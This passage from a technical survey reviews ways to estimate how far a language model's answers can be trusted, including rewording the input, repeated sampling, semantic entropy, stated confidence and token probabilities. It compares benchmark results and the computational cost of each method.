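The score is high when the gradient is large and changes direction under noise. Liew and colleagues report that, on a direct measure of this kind, stubborn errors were on average 2.5 times more sensitive than facts. They also report that their score detected errors better than entropy did.

However, $S$ shrinks towards zero as the probability of an answer approaches 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong, because the gradient does too. The supporting proof assumes a gradient of exactly zero, which would make $S$ zero for every answer. The method may therefore work best for stable errors to which the model assigns a probability somewhat below 100%. It also requires access to the weights, so it cannot be used on closed models.

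### Stability and the difficulty of the question

The score also partly reflects how hard a question is, which is related to whether the answer is right but is a separate matter. Bao and colleagues tested this with 500 problems from each of two mathematics sets, HARP and E2H-AMC. Eight models answered every problem. For a given model $m$, they defined the difficulty of problem $p$ as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong:

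$$D_m(p)=\frac17\sum_{k\ne m}\mathbf 1\{\text{model } k \text{ is wrong on } p\}.$$

Leaving out model $m$ prevents its own mistakes from automatically creating a correlation. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between this difficulty and several signals from model $m$. Perturbation inconsistency is one minus the pairwise agreement among answers to seven edited versions. The last two columns average the results for both sets.

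| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 | 0.138 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.211 |
| Token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 | 0.164 |

Perturbation inconsistency tracks difficulty a little better than semantic entropy, and both do much better than token entropy, the average spread of the model's next-token probabilities. Solution length does about as well as the first two and needs no extra model calls. The results for perturbation inconsistency and semantic entropy come from four models per set, and those for token entropy and solution length come from eight, so small differences between the signals mean little. The link with difficulty also appeared outside mathematics, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.48 in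 tests of logic, reading comprehension and general knowledge.

In the column for right answers, the model's answers were less stable on problems that other models often got wrong. Differences in correctness cannot explain this correlation, because the model's original answer was right on every problem in that column.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. A guess on a five-option question is right one time in five, and lucky guesses are probably more common on hard problems and less stable under edits. But the correlation for right answers was higher on E2H-AMC (0.550), where the model is prompted for the answer itself, than on HARP (0.423), where it is prompted for a letter. Lucky guesses should be rarer without options, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

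A confidence score can look better than it is if it tracks question difficulty. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and a model answers 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones would have an AUROC of 81% on the whole test. On the hard questions alone, where a user most needs help, its AUROC would be 50%. Reporting AUROC separately for questions of similar difficulty would show how much of a score's performance comes from tracking difficulty.

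Difficulty also poorly predicts mistakes that only one model makes. Of the eight models, only Qwen3-8B missed harp_1008, so a score that closely followed difficulty would have rated its wrong answer as likely to be correct.

### The noise floor and the paraphrase baseline

Some of the variation in a model's output would occur without any edit to the input, and some would occur whatever the edit was. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds in bias testing, where researchers change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the output to that detail.

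In one experiment, swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer to 14.1% of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the paraphrasing result for comparison, the gender result would have looked like evidence of bias.

A second experiment used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The researchers swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty or made the language more colourful. With two Llama models, these four edits and three questions make 24 combinations. For each combination, they tested whether the edit had a larger effect than sampling noise:

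1. Collect ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the edited prompt, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Measure how different the two sets of answers are, and average this over the 100 patients.
3. For each patient, pool the 20 answers, divide them at random into two new sets of ten, and measure the average difference again.
4. Repeat step 3 10,000 times and count how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

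This is a permutation test. If the edit has no effect, the real division should look like any of the random ones. After correcting for multiple tests, the difference was too large to attribute to sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations.

The researchers then compared the same edits with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens where possible. Of the 14 effects, 12 were not significantly larger than the effect of paraphrasing. The other two were effects of colourful language on the smaller model, for two of the three questions. The second comparison used different statistics and was more demanding, so the choice of baseline may not explain all 12 non-significant results.

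When a confidence score is computed without rerunning the unedited prompt, some of the variation attributed to wording may be sampling noise. The score can still rank answers, since sampling noise is also a sign of uncertainty. But showing that the edits contributed anything requires either comparing the results with the same number of reruns of the original prompt or using greedy decoding, which removes sampling noise.

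A few control runs are not enough to show whether rewording changed the answer to a single question. Suppose five runs of the original prompt all give "yes", while five edited prompts give "yes" twice and "no" three times. This difference could be due to chance, since randomly dividing the ten answers into two groups of five would put all three "no" answers in the edited group one time in 12. Estimating the noise floor over a whole set of questions is more practical.

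The size of the edit also affects the score. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. If a program rewrites some questions heavily and others lightly, the questions' scores are not directly comparable.

A paraphrase baseline would be especially useful for meaning-changing edits. In the translation example, replacing "John" changed *Quelle* in two of four cases, which was taken as evidence that the name influenced the word. If a meaning-preserving edit of similar size changed *Quelle* just as often, the translation would still be unstable, but there would be no reason to attribute the instability to "John" in particular.

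### False alarms from format

Layout can change a correct answer to a wrong one. Presenting the options for harp_3818 as a table changed Qwen3-8B's answer from E, which was correct, to A. Ganesh and colleagues found that shuffling the options in Med-HALT changed the answer to at least half the questions for five of the six models they list, while overall accuracy hardly changed. They took each choice directly from the model's probabilities, so misread responses did not cause these changes.

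However, many of these changes probably deserved a low score, because the six models answered only 28% to 35% of the questions correctly and so were often close to guessing. Shuffling the options is a reasonable test in that situation. It is more likely to cause false alarms when a model knows the subject but tends to favour options in a certain position.

The program that reads the answers can also create changes that the model never made. If the answer options are reordered, comparing their letters instead of their content makes an unchanged choice look different. Written answers need some standardisation too. The program that Bao and colleagues used removes commas so that "1,000" matches "1000", but the same rule would make the pair "1,2" match the number 12. Length limits are another risk. On the original E2H-AMC problems, 41 of Qwen3-8B's 500 responses reached the limit. All 41 still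 contained a readable answer, but a tighter limit could leave some without one.

### Several right answers

The score is misleading when a task has several right answers, even if a perfect reader judges which outputs mean the same thing. For example, a request for a prime number below 20 has eight correct answers. A model that picks among them at random would match its original answer only one time in eight when the request is reworded, and its semantic entropy would approach 2.08, even though every answer is correct. The same applies to requests for a slogan, a recipe or a summary.

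Differences in wording are easier to handle than differences in content. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Llama's responses under different decoding settings had identical text only 34% of the time, but their labels agreed 85% of the time. A score that compared the text would have found far more disagreement than one that compared the labels. The 85% somewhat overstates how often the responses shared a meaning, since two different wrong answers can receive the same label.

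For open-ended tasks, counting contradictions works better than counting differences. "Seven" and "eleven" are different replies to a request for a prime number, but they do not contradict each other. Counting contradictions would still miss a prize invented in one version of a biography if the other versions never mention it. Requiring the other versions to support each claim would catch the invention, but it would also cast doubt on every true detail they leave out.

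## Accuracy compared with token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence

Papers that introduce a method use their own models, questions and number of answers, so their results are hard to compare. Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods under common conditions with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions from each of four datasets. Methods that compare repeated answers used five answers per question. SPUQ and Inv-Entropy also used five: one to the original question and one to each of four rewordings.

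Three of the sets have open-ended questions. TriviaQA has trivia questions, HotpotQA has questions that require several facts, and CoQA has conversations about a passage. The table shows AUROC for each set, averaged over the four models, and ECE averaged over all models and sets.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | All three | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ (rewording) | 80.3% | 79.6% | 72.8% | 77.6% | 0.14 |
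| Inv-Entropy (rewording) | 79.9% | 76.2% | 70.6% | 75.6% | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 76.8% | 78.2% | 73.3% | 76.1% | 0.16 |
| SEU | 76.6% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 76.5% | 0.21 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.2% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 0.15 |
| Stated confidence, asked once | 77.1% | 78.9% | 75.4% | 77.1% | 0.14 |
| Stated confidence, asked five times | 84.0% | 84.1% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 0.09 |
| DiNCo | 79.8% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 0.13 |
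| SteerConf | 83.1% | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.6% | 0.16 |

SEU measures how similar the embeddings of the repeated answers are. SelfCheckGPT measures how strongly the repeated answers contradict the answer under test. For stated confidence, the table uses the best version, in which the model lists several candidate answers and splits 100% confidence among them and "none of the above". The repeated version does this five times and averages the confidence given to answers with the same meaning.

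Rewording the input gives no clear advantage. SPUQ ranks sixth and Inv-Entropy last among the eleven methods that score only the similarity of answers, though less than three points separate first from last. Inv-Entropy's standard version uses 50 answers, so testing it with five may understate its accuracy. Asking the model once for its confidence works about as well as these methods, and asking five times adds another five points. However, accuracy depends on how the request is made. Asking once for an answer and a single number gave an AUROC of 72.2%, and phrases such as "I am not very sure", converted into numbers, gave 69.8%.

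The ECE figures need more caution because many of these methods do not produce probabilities. Wang and Zhang had to rescale their scores, and they treat ECE as secondary evidence for the answer-comparison methods. In their benchmark, SPUQ's ECE is only about 7% lower than semantic entropy's, whereas Gao and colleagues reported an average reduction of about 50% against other methods. Repeated sampling also used a high temperature in the benchmark, so the smaller gap may mean that much of the original reduction came from raising the temperature, but the rescaling prevents a firm conclusion.

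### Combining agreement with stated confidence

SteerConf, which has the highest average AUROC, edits the instructions instead of the question. It asks the same question several times while telling the model to be more or less cautious, and it collects an answer and a stated confidence each time. If $\bar c$ is the mean confidence, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $a$ the share of answers that match the most common one, the score is

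$$C=\bar c\times\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\bar c}\times a.$$

Suppose a model states confidences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the middle factor is 0.84. If four of the five answers agree, the score is 0.76 × 0.84 × 0.8, or 0.51.

Multiplying by two factors that are at most 1 can only lower the mean, so the scores tend to be too low for an accurate model. GPT-5-mini answered 96% of the CoQA questions correctly with SteerConf, but its ECE was 0.44, which suggests an average score of about 0.52. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the model reacting too strongly to the most cautious instruction. The AUROC was still 78%, so the scores were more useful for ranking answers than as probabilities.

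The most similar method without edits is probably asking the model repeatedly for one answer and one confidence score, which had an AUROC of 80.8%. Varying the instruction may therefore add about two points, although the two methods also combine the scores differently.

DiNCo takes another approach to overconfidence, by checking whether the model is also confident in rival answers. If it gives one answer 90% and a contradictory answer 60%, both figures cannot be right. DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.5 to get 0.6, then averages this with the agreement between repeated answers. (The full formula also gives less weight to rivals that duplicate one another or do not clearly contradict the answer.)

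SPUQ's intra-sample score averages stated confidence over several rewordings, but Wang and Zhang tested only the inter-sample score, which compares answers. The intra-sample score might have done better, since repeating a request for stated confidence helped so much.

Comparing answers worked less well on the fourth set, TruthfulQA, which was multiple-choice. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 69.2%, compared with 80.0% for a single request in which the model gave its top two answers with a confidence for each. This would be expected if many of the errors are misconceptions that a model repeats consistently. SteerConf's AUROC also fell, to 76.5%.

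UF Calibration, one of the two best methods on this set, edits the input by replacing the text of the option that the model chose with "all other options are wrong" and then asks again. A model that was confident in its first answer should reject the remaining options and choose the same position, so a move to another option indicates low confidence. UF Calibration combines this test with the spread of repeated answers and reached an AUROC of 85.6%. The other leading method, T3, reached 85.8% by having the model write an argument for every option before it states its confidence. As with FESTA's reversed questions about images, an edit that should change the output in a known way seems to reveal more than another paraphrase would.

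### What rewording adds to repeated sampling

SPUQ and SEU are the most closely matched methods in the benchmark. Both start from five answers and use the same embedding model to measure similarity, but SEU repeats the original question while SPUQ rewords it. On average, SPUQ's AUROC is one point higher.

That average combines opposite results on different datasets. SPUQ does better than SEU for all four models on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA, by an average of 3.0 points, but worse for all four on CoQA, by an average of 2.9. Of the eleven methods that compare answers, the two that use rewording have the highest average AUROCs on TriviaQA and the lowest on CoQA.

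The most extreme results follow the same pattern. With GPT-5-mini, SPUQ has the highest AUROC of the eleven methods on both TriviaQA (78.6%, compared with 70.8% for semantic entropy) and HotpotQA (80.7%, compared with 74.9%). With Qwen3-4B on CoQA, its AUROC is 70.5%, more than seven points below the best method. Single results like these are less reliable than the overall pattern. For example, GPT-5-mini makes only about 25 mistakes on 500 CoQA questions, so any AUROC calculated from them could easily be ten points off.

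The results on CoQA are probably poor because its questions come from conversations. A follow-up such as "Where did he go next?" makes sense only after the earlier questions, and rewording it can easily change what it refers to. The passage may also largely determine the answer, in which case rewording the question tests very little. Pedapati and colleagues' results on SQuAD support this second explanation, since reordering the passage was the most useful edit there.

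SPUQ and SEU also compare answers differently. SPUQ compares each new answer with the original one and gives less weight to distant rewordings, while SEU compares every pair of answers and weights the pairs equally. Whether answers are compared with the original or with each other probably explains little of the gap. SelfCheckGPT compares them with the original, while a method called Deg averages how strongly the answers in each pair imply each other. Both use the same entailment model on answers to the unchanged question, and their average AUROCs differ by less than half a point on each of the three sets.

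How the answers are compared affects accuracy at least as much as the rewording does. Deg averages 78.2%, 1.6 points more than SEU. Wang and Zhang suggest that embeddings capture general similarity but can miss a conflict over a name, date or quantity. Two answers that give different birth years for the same person may have nearly identical embeddings. An entailment model is more likely to detect the contradiction. The benchmark includes no method that combines rewording with an entailment model.

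### Direct comparisons with token probabilities

The benchmark also leaves out token probabilities, because it covers only black-box methods. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared token probabilities with paraphrasing on Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The team used 500 questions each from SQuAD and TriviaQA, and asked the SQuAD questions both with and without the accompanying passage. For paraphrasing, the model answered three versions of each question eight times each, and the score was the semantic entropy of the 24 answers.

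They also tested a more elaborate way to group the answers. Ordinary semantic entropy groups them with an entailment model, which can give unstable results when answers differ in length. The improved version first merges identical answers and those with very similar embeddings, then applies the entailment model to the rest, and finally reconsiders borderline cases. The table shows AUROC averaged over the two models.

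| Score | SQuAD with passage | SQuAD without passage | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 59.8% | 60.6% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| P(True) | 61.3% | 71.1% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Semantic entropy | 57.4% | 71.8% | 82.3% | 70.5% |
| Semantic entropy with paraphrases | 56.1% | 69.2% | 83.5% | 69.6% |
| Semantic entropy, improved grouping | 71.8% | 75.1% | 85.2% | 77.3% |
| Paraphrases and improved grouping | 70.8% | 78.0% | 87.9% | 78.9% |

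P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True".

With ordinary grouping, paraphrasing changed the AUROC by between -7 and +4 points and lowered the average slightly. With improved grouping, it raised the average by 1.6 points. Nearly all of that gain came from Qwen3-14B on questions without a passage, where paraphrasing added about five points on each set. Improved grouping alone added almost seven points. Paraphrasing again did not help when the question came with a passage, as on CoQA.

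Both versions with paraphrases easily beat token likelihood on average, but token likelihood is a weak probability-based measure. Tong and colleagues also tested token entropy and report AUROCs between 17% and 32%, so far below 50% that the score's sign was probably reversed. Correcting the sign gives an average AUROC of 76.2%, well above semantic entropy with ordinary grouping and less than three points below the full method with paraphrases.

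*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did not test input edits, but it compared 16 other scores on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models that answered without written reasoning. It ranked the scores by seven measures of ranking, calibration and selective answering. Deg and EigV, two scores based on entailment between repeated answers, came first. The probability of the whole answer came next, ahead of scores based on the model's judgement of itself.

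Differences between methods on the same test could be small. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, Deg and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 69.9%, compared with 71.0% for perplexity, a length-corrected form of the answer's probability. Stated confidence reached only 57.7%. On HumanEval, perplexity had an AUROC of 63.8% and Deg 54.6%, though the margins of error are large because the test has only 164 programming problems. An entailment model trained on ordinary sentences may be poorly suited to judging whether two programs do the same thing.

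Ou and colleagues also found that self-evaluation worked better in larger models than in smaller ones, and better in Qwen3 than in Llama 3.2. This helps explain why stated confidence did poorly in their study but well in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, which used larger models, allowed written reasoning and included better ways of asking models for their confidence.

These comparisons give little reason to prefer rewording when good probability scores are available, because its advantage over them is small and varies between models. For users who see only the model's text, rewording can help with stand-alone factual questions, but asking the model several times how confident it is looks stronger.

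### Probability-based estimates for translation

In translation, a low token probability often means only that several wordings are acceptable. In 2020, Fomicheva and colleagues estimated quality from the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, but entropy doesn't depend on which token the system chose. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) proposes a correction that takes account of both the distribution and the chosen token.

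Their method, boosted probability, works in four steps:

1. At each position in the output, sort the possible tokens by probability.
2. Look for large drops between neighbours in the list. For text translation, a drop must exceed both 0.1 and 30% of the higher probability.
3. Treat the tokens above the last large drop as a group of good options. If the chosen token belongs to the group, its score is the group's total probability. Otherwise, it keeps its own probability.
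4. Average the token scores over the sentence.

In one of their examples, a system translating Vietnamese speech into English could reasonably continue with a comma, "like" or "such as". Suppose these have probabilities of 0.34, 0.30 and 0.24, and the next option has 0.03. The only large drop comes after the third option, so each of the three gets a score of 0.88, their combined probability. Using only its own probability, each would score at most 0.34, even though all three are reasonable.

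The table shows the average correlation between each score and the output of XCOMET-XL, a trained metric that uses a reference translation.

| Task | Sequence probability | Token entropy | Boosted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech translation (four tests) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Text translation (four tests) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Boosted probability's correlation with output quality is more than double that of sequence probability. Some of the gain probably comes from correcting for length, because sequence probability penalises long sentences while boosted probability averages the token scores. In speech translation, token entropy, which is also an average, does almost as well as boosted probability.

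These figures suggest that the probability baselines in earlier tests of perturbation were too weak. The baseline in Andreeva's tests on speech had a correlation of only 0.121 with translation quality. Dinh and Niehues got similarly low correlations from the sequence probability of another system, Whisper, but correlations between 0.31 and 0.42 from boosted probability. A better baseline might have removed a good part of the apparent advantage of editing the recording, though the two studies used different systems, languages and recordings.

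The same concern applies to their 2023 method of replacing source words, which beat log probability only slightly in most languages. No published work compares that method with boosted probability, a newer score that needs no extra translations and would be harder to beat than log probability.

Trained estimators still do better where human quality ratings exist. Dinh and Niehues use one of them, CometKiwi, as an upper benchmark for their method, and note that by 2022 such estimators were already approaching the accuracy of reference-based metrics. In the 2025 conference task, large language models had still not surpassed standard reference-based metrics at scoring individual segments. A trained estimator is therefore the natural first choice for a language pair and type of text covered by its training. Results for Japanese and for gender errors suggest that perturbation is more useful for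 a closed system in a language with few ratings, or for a kind of error missing from the training data.

### Whether confidence scores survive a change of prompt

*Calibration Is Not Enough*, a January 2026 study, measures how ten confidence scores vary with the wording of prompts and answers, using 11 models and four question sets. Its three measures do not require knowing the correct answer.

Robustness measures how stable confidence is when the instructions are reworded but the answer stays the same. The researchers kept the question fixed, decoded greedily and used ten equivalent instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they took the standard deviation of the confidence over the prompts that produced equivalent answers. Robustness is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations.

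Stability applies the same formula to sampled answers that mean the same thing. Sensitivity tests whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. It takes the difference in confidence between the most common and least common of ten sampled answers, then subtracts the typical difference between answers that mean the same thing. If "Paris" is the most common answer and always gets a confidence of 0.9, and "Lyon" is the least common and always gets 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.5.

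The study did not test scores based on agreement between answers, such as semantic entropy or SPUQ, because its own measures require several answers. The table shows averages over the 11 models, first for SciQ (science questions) and then for PopQA (factual questions).

| Score | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 68% / 84% | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
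| Sequence probability, rescaled | 68% / 84% | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| Boosted probability | 73% / 86% | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| P(True) | 73% / 80% | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 64% / 66% | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| P(IK), trained on the question | 68% / 82% | 0.98 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| SAPLMA, trained on the answer | 75% / 88% | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.21 / 0.10 |

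P(IK) and SAPLMA are small classifiers that take the model's internal values as input and are trained on labelled examples. P(IK) uses the values at the end of the question, before the model answers, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It still has a good AUROC because it tracks how hard the questions are. In the study's simulation, a score that depended only on difficulty had an AUROC of 83% and an ECE of 0.01, but zero sensitivity.

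Most of the scores change little when the instructions change. This result is less impressive because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so robustness cannot fall below 0.5. Even a simulated score that assigned confidences of 0 and 1 at random, according to difficulty, had a stability of 0.72.

Robustness and sensitivity also depend on how widely a score's values are spread. Rescaling sequence probability leaves its AUROC unchanged, but on SciQ it raises robustness from 0.94 to 0.99 and cuts sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04. Rescaling appears to have squeezed the values together, which reduces both unwanted and useful differences. Low sensitivity therefore doesn't always mean that a score ranks answers badly. Boosted probability has a sensitivity of only 0.01 on SciQ but a higher AUROC than sequence probability. It is less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.18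 compared with 0.08 on SciQ, and 0.58 compared with 0.39 on PopQA. Boosted probability adds up the probabilities of several options, which makes more sense for translations, where many wordings are right, than for factual questions, where the options may be rival answers.

Stated confidence has close to the maximum robustness but an AUROC of only 64% to 66%. Its ECE on PopQA is 0.61, so the models stated nearly the same misplaced confidence however the researchers phrased the instructions. Averaging stated confidence over such mild rewordings would correct very little. SteerConf's instructions about caution are a much stronger edit, which may be why they reveal differences that neutral rewording does not.

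## What the extra model calls cost and what they buy

Most perturbation scores take several times as much computation as the answer being judged. The table shows the extra computation for one input with ten content words, assuming five repeated samples, five rewordings or, for translation, 30 replacements per word.

| Source of the score | Extra runs of the model | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 |
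| Stated confidence | 0 or 1, very short | 0 |
| Repeated sampling | 5 | 0 |
| Rewording | 5 | 1 to write the edits, 5 to check them |
| Word replacement | 300 | 10 predictions by a small masked language model |

Rewording can require more requests than this. Taparia and colleagues asked a small model, GPT-5-nano, for five paraphrases in a single request. In their main experiments, Bao and colleagues used 21 calls per problem on top of the original answer, including one to write each of seven edits and another to check it.

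Word replacement needs even more model calls if it covers every token. In Dinh and Niehues's example about John and the hot spring, replacing all 11 tokens, including the full stop, would raise the number of extra translations from 180 to 330.

Comparing the answers also takes compute. Anchored agreement needs one comparison per new answer, but methods that compare every pair need $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons for $k$ answers, which is 10 for five answers, 45 for ten and 1,225 for the 50 that *Inv-Entropy* collects. A small entailment model can make these comparisons with little compute, but a large language model acting as judge needs much more.

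### Tokens and waiting time

Calls differ greatly in size, so tokens measure the extra computation better than the number of calls does. The short example assumes a 30-token question and a 10-token answer. The long example assumes a 150-token problem and 4,143 tokens of output, the average output length for Qwen3-8B when Bao and colleagues had it reason step by step. The table counts the extra tokens written, assuming each rewording is as long as the original.

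| Source of the score | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 5 | 5 |
| Five repeated samples | 50 | 20,715 |
| Five rewordings: writing and checking them | 155 | 755 |
| Five rewordings: answering them | 50 | 20,715 |
| Five rewordings: total | 205 | 21,470 |

With the short answer, rewording takes four times as much computing as repeated sampling, because writing the reworded questions takes more tokens than answering them. With the long answer, the difference is under 4%. Wang and Zhang rate SPUQ and repeated sampling as needing equal computing, which is reasonable in their benchmark because the models reason before answering. A smaller model can write the edits, and rules that change spacing or layout need almost no computing.

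Waiting time depends on how many calls can run at once. At 50 tokens per second, the long answer takes 83 seconds. Six such answers take over eight minutes one after another but about 83 seconds in parallel, though in practice the wait is as long as the slowest run. Rewording adds 15 seconds at the start, because the model can't answer the edited questions until they are written. For the short answer, rewording raises the wait from 0.2 seconds to 3.2 seconds, or to 0.8 seconds if the five rewordings are written in parallel. Running calls in parallel doesn't change the total computation or, usually, the bill.

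### Reusing cached computation

Before a language model writes anything, it processes the prompt and stores intermediate results for each token. In most language models, a token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts can share results up to the first token where they differ. Repeated sampling uses the same prompt each time and can reuse all of its results. If "hit" replaces "reach" in "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60", only the results for "Will Jay-Z" are reusable, and a version that begins "Is it likely" can't reuse any.

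Caching matters most when a long text comes with a short question. With a 3,000-token passage, six runs process about 18,000 passage tokens without caching and 3,000 with it. Rewording the question keeps this saving as long as the passage comes first, as it does in Bao and colleagues' reading-comprehension prompts. Reordering the passage's sentences was the most useful edit for such questions in Pedapati and colleagues' tests, but the model then has to reprocess everything from the first moved sentence onwards.

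Caching saves little on the long answer in the example above, where the problem has 150 tokens and the output has over 4,000. It also does not help with the dedicated translation models that Dinh and Niehues tested. These models process the source sentence in both directions, so replacing one word changes the stored results for every word.

### How many edits are enough

If each edit independently leaves the answer unchanged with probability $a$, the share of matching answers among $k$ edits has a standard error of

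$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{k}}.$$

For $a=0.8$, the standard error is 0.18 with five edits and 0.09 with twenty. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, which helps explain why SPUQ's results levelled off at about five rewordings.

Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples for one model, Qwen3-4B. With more samples, AUROC generally rose for methods that compare answers, but fluctuated with no steady gain for stated confidence. Asking the model five times for its confidence in several candidate answers still beat asking once, by four to eight points depending on the questions, so a few requests are useful even though more may not be.

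A user with a fixed number of runs also has to divide them between new wordings and repeats. Cox and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5. The table shows AUROC for the total variance of the answers.

| Questions and total answers | 1 wording | 2 wordings | 3 wordings | 4 wordings | 6 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 6 answers | 79.0% | 82.9% | 84.3% | – | 84.9% |
| TriviaQA, 12 answers | 83.5% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 87.4% | 86.4% |
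| Natural Questions, 6 answers | 66.8% | 68.2% | 68.9% | – | 69.6% |
| Natural Questions, 12 answers | 69.2% | 70.2% | 70.8% | 71.1% | 72.0% |

With six answers, adding a second wording brings the largest gain. Doubling the number of answers to twelve improves on the best six-answer result by at most 2.5 points. The standard deviations are mostly around one point, so the choice between three, four and six wordings matters little. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the benefit of extra wordings varies between models.

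Small samples also lead to underestimates of semantic entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by estimating the total number of meanings, including those missing from the sample. That estimate alone detected wrong answers as well as or better than many leading scores.

### Stopping early

A program that needs only a pass/fail verdict can often stop before it has used every edit. Suppose an answer passes if at least five of seven edited prompts reproduce it. The fifth match or the third mismatch then settles the verdict. For harp_1008, where the answers to all seven edited prompts contradicted the original, the program could stop after three runs, and for harp_3818 it could stop after five. If each edited prompt has a 95% chance of reproducing the answer, the program would need 5.3 runs on average.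 The verdict is the same as with all seven runs, but the runs can no longer all happen in parallel, so stopping early saves computation but increases waiting time.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, developed a more flexible rule for deciding how many samples to draw when estimating semantic entropy. Their program keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy, updates it after each sample, and stops once the distribution is narrow enough. Hard questions therefore get more samples. The program also uses token probabilities. If the model gave one answer a probability of 0.9, the meaning of that answer must have a probability of at least 0.9, so a single sample can show that the entropy is fairly low.

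On average, their estimator needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC. That reduces ten samples to about six, and the pairs to compare from 45 to 15. But the full method needs token probabilities and a small training set that shows how many meanings to expect, so someone who sees only text can't use it.

Other stopping rules have different aims. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) uses the spread of answers to related questions to decide when a model's most common answer is clear. *BEACON* (2025) looks for the best answer and stops when further samples are unlikely to improve on it. Either rule might stop too soon to give an accurate confidence score. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs from a model evaluation without changing its overall conclusions, but it measures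 average benchmark performance, not confidence in one answer.

With long reasoning, a program can also stop generating an answer partway through. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule that discards an attempt when its uncertainty becomes unusually high compared with a few complete attempts at the same problem. This would be risky for a perturbation score, because the discarded attempts may be the ones that disagree, and without them an unstable answer would look stable.

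### Editing only doubtful inputs, or none

Another way to save calls is to first check a score that takes little compute, such as token probability, and edit only the inputs whose answers look doubtful. If 70% of questions score high enough to skip editing and the rest get seven edits each, the average falls from 7 extra runs per question to 2.1. But this can miss mistakes that editing would have caught. GPT-3 gave its wrong answer about Jay-Z a probability of 92%, so that answer would have passed a 90% threshold.

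Trained predictors called probes can avoid the extra runs. They usually work from a model's internal values, as P(IK) and SAPLMA do. According to *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a probe typically needs only one pass through the model and often works well on questions like those in its training data. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) calculates scores from 16 extra samples per question, then trains a logistic regression to predict them from the internal values near the end of the answer.

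*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it. One probe learns to judge correctness from the model's internal values after the solution, and a second learns to predict the first probe's confidence from the values before the solution. A system could then send a question elsewhere without first generating a long answer. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method called CaTS, which trains the model itself to estimate how well its repeated answers would agree and uses the estimate to stop sampling early.

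Training a predictor should also work for perturbation scores. Scoring 1,000 training questions with seven edits each takes 7,000 runs, and the predictor would save that many over the next 1,000 questions. Like the score itself, a predictor of stability cannot be expected to flag an error that the model makes consistently.

A probe also has to beat simpler predictors. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict, before a model answers, how sensitive it will be to shortcuts in physics questions. The probe's AUROC was 76%, compared with 73% for a predictor fitted to the model's entropy and 67% for a check that queries the model twice. With 135 groups of questions, the difference between the probe and the entropy predictor could easily be due to chance.

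### Abstaining, review and stronger models

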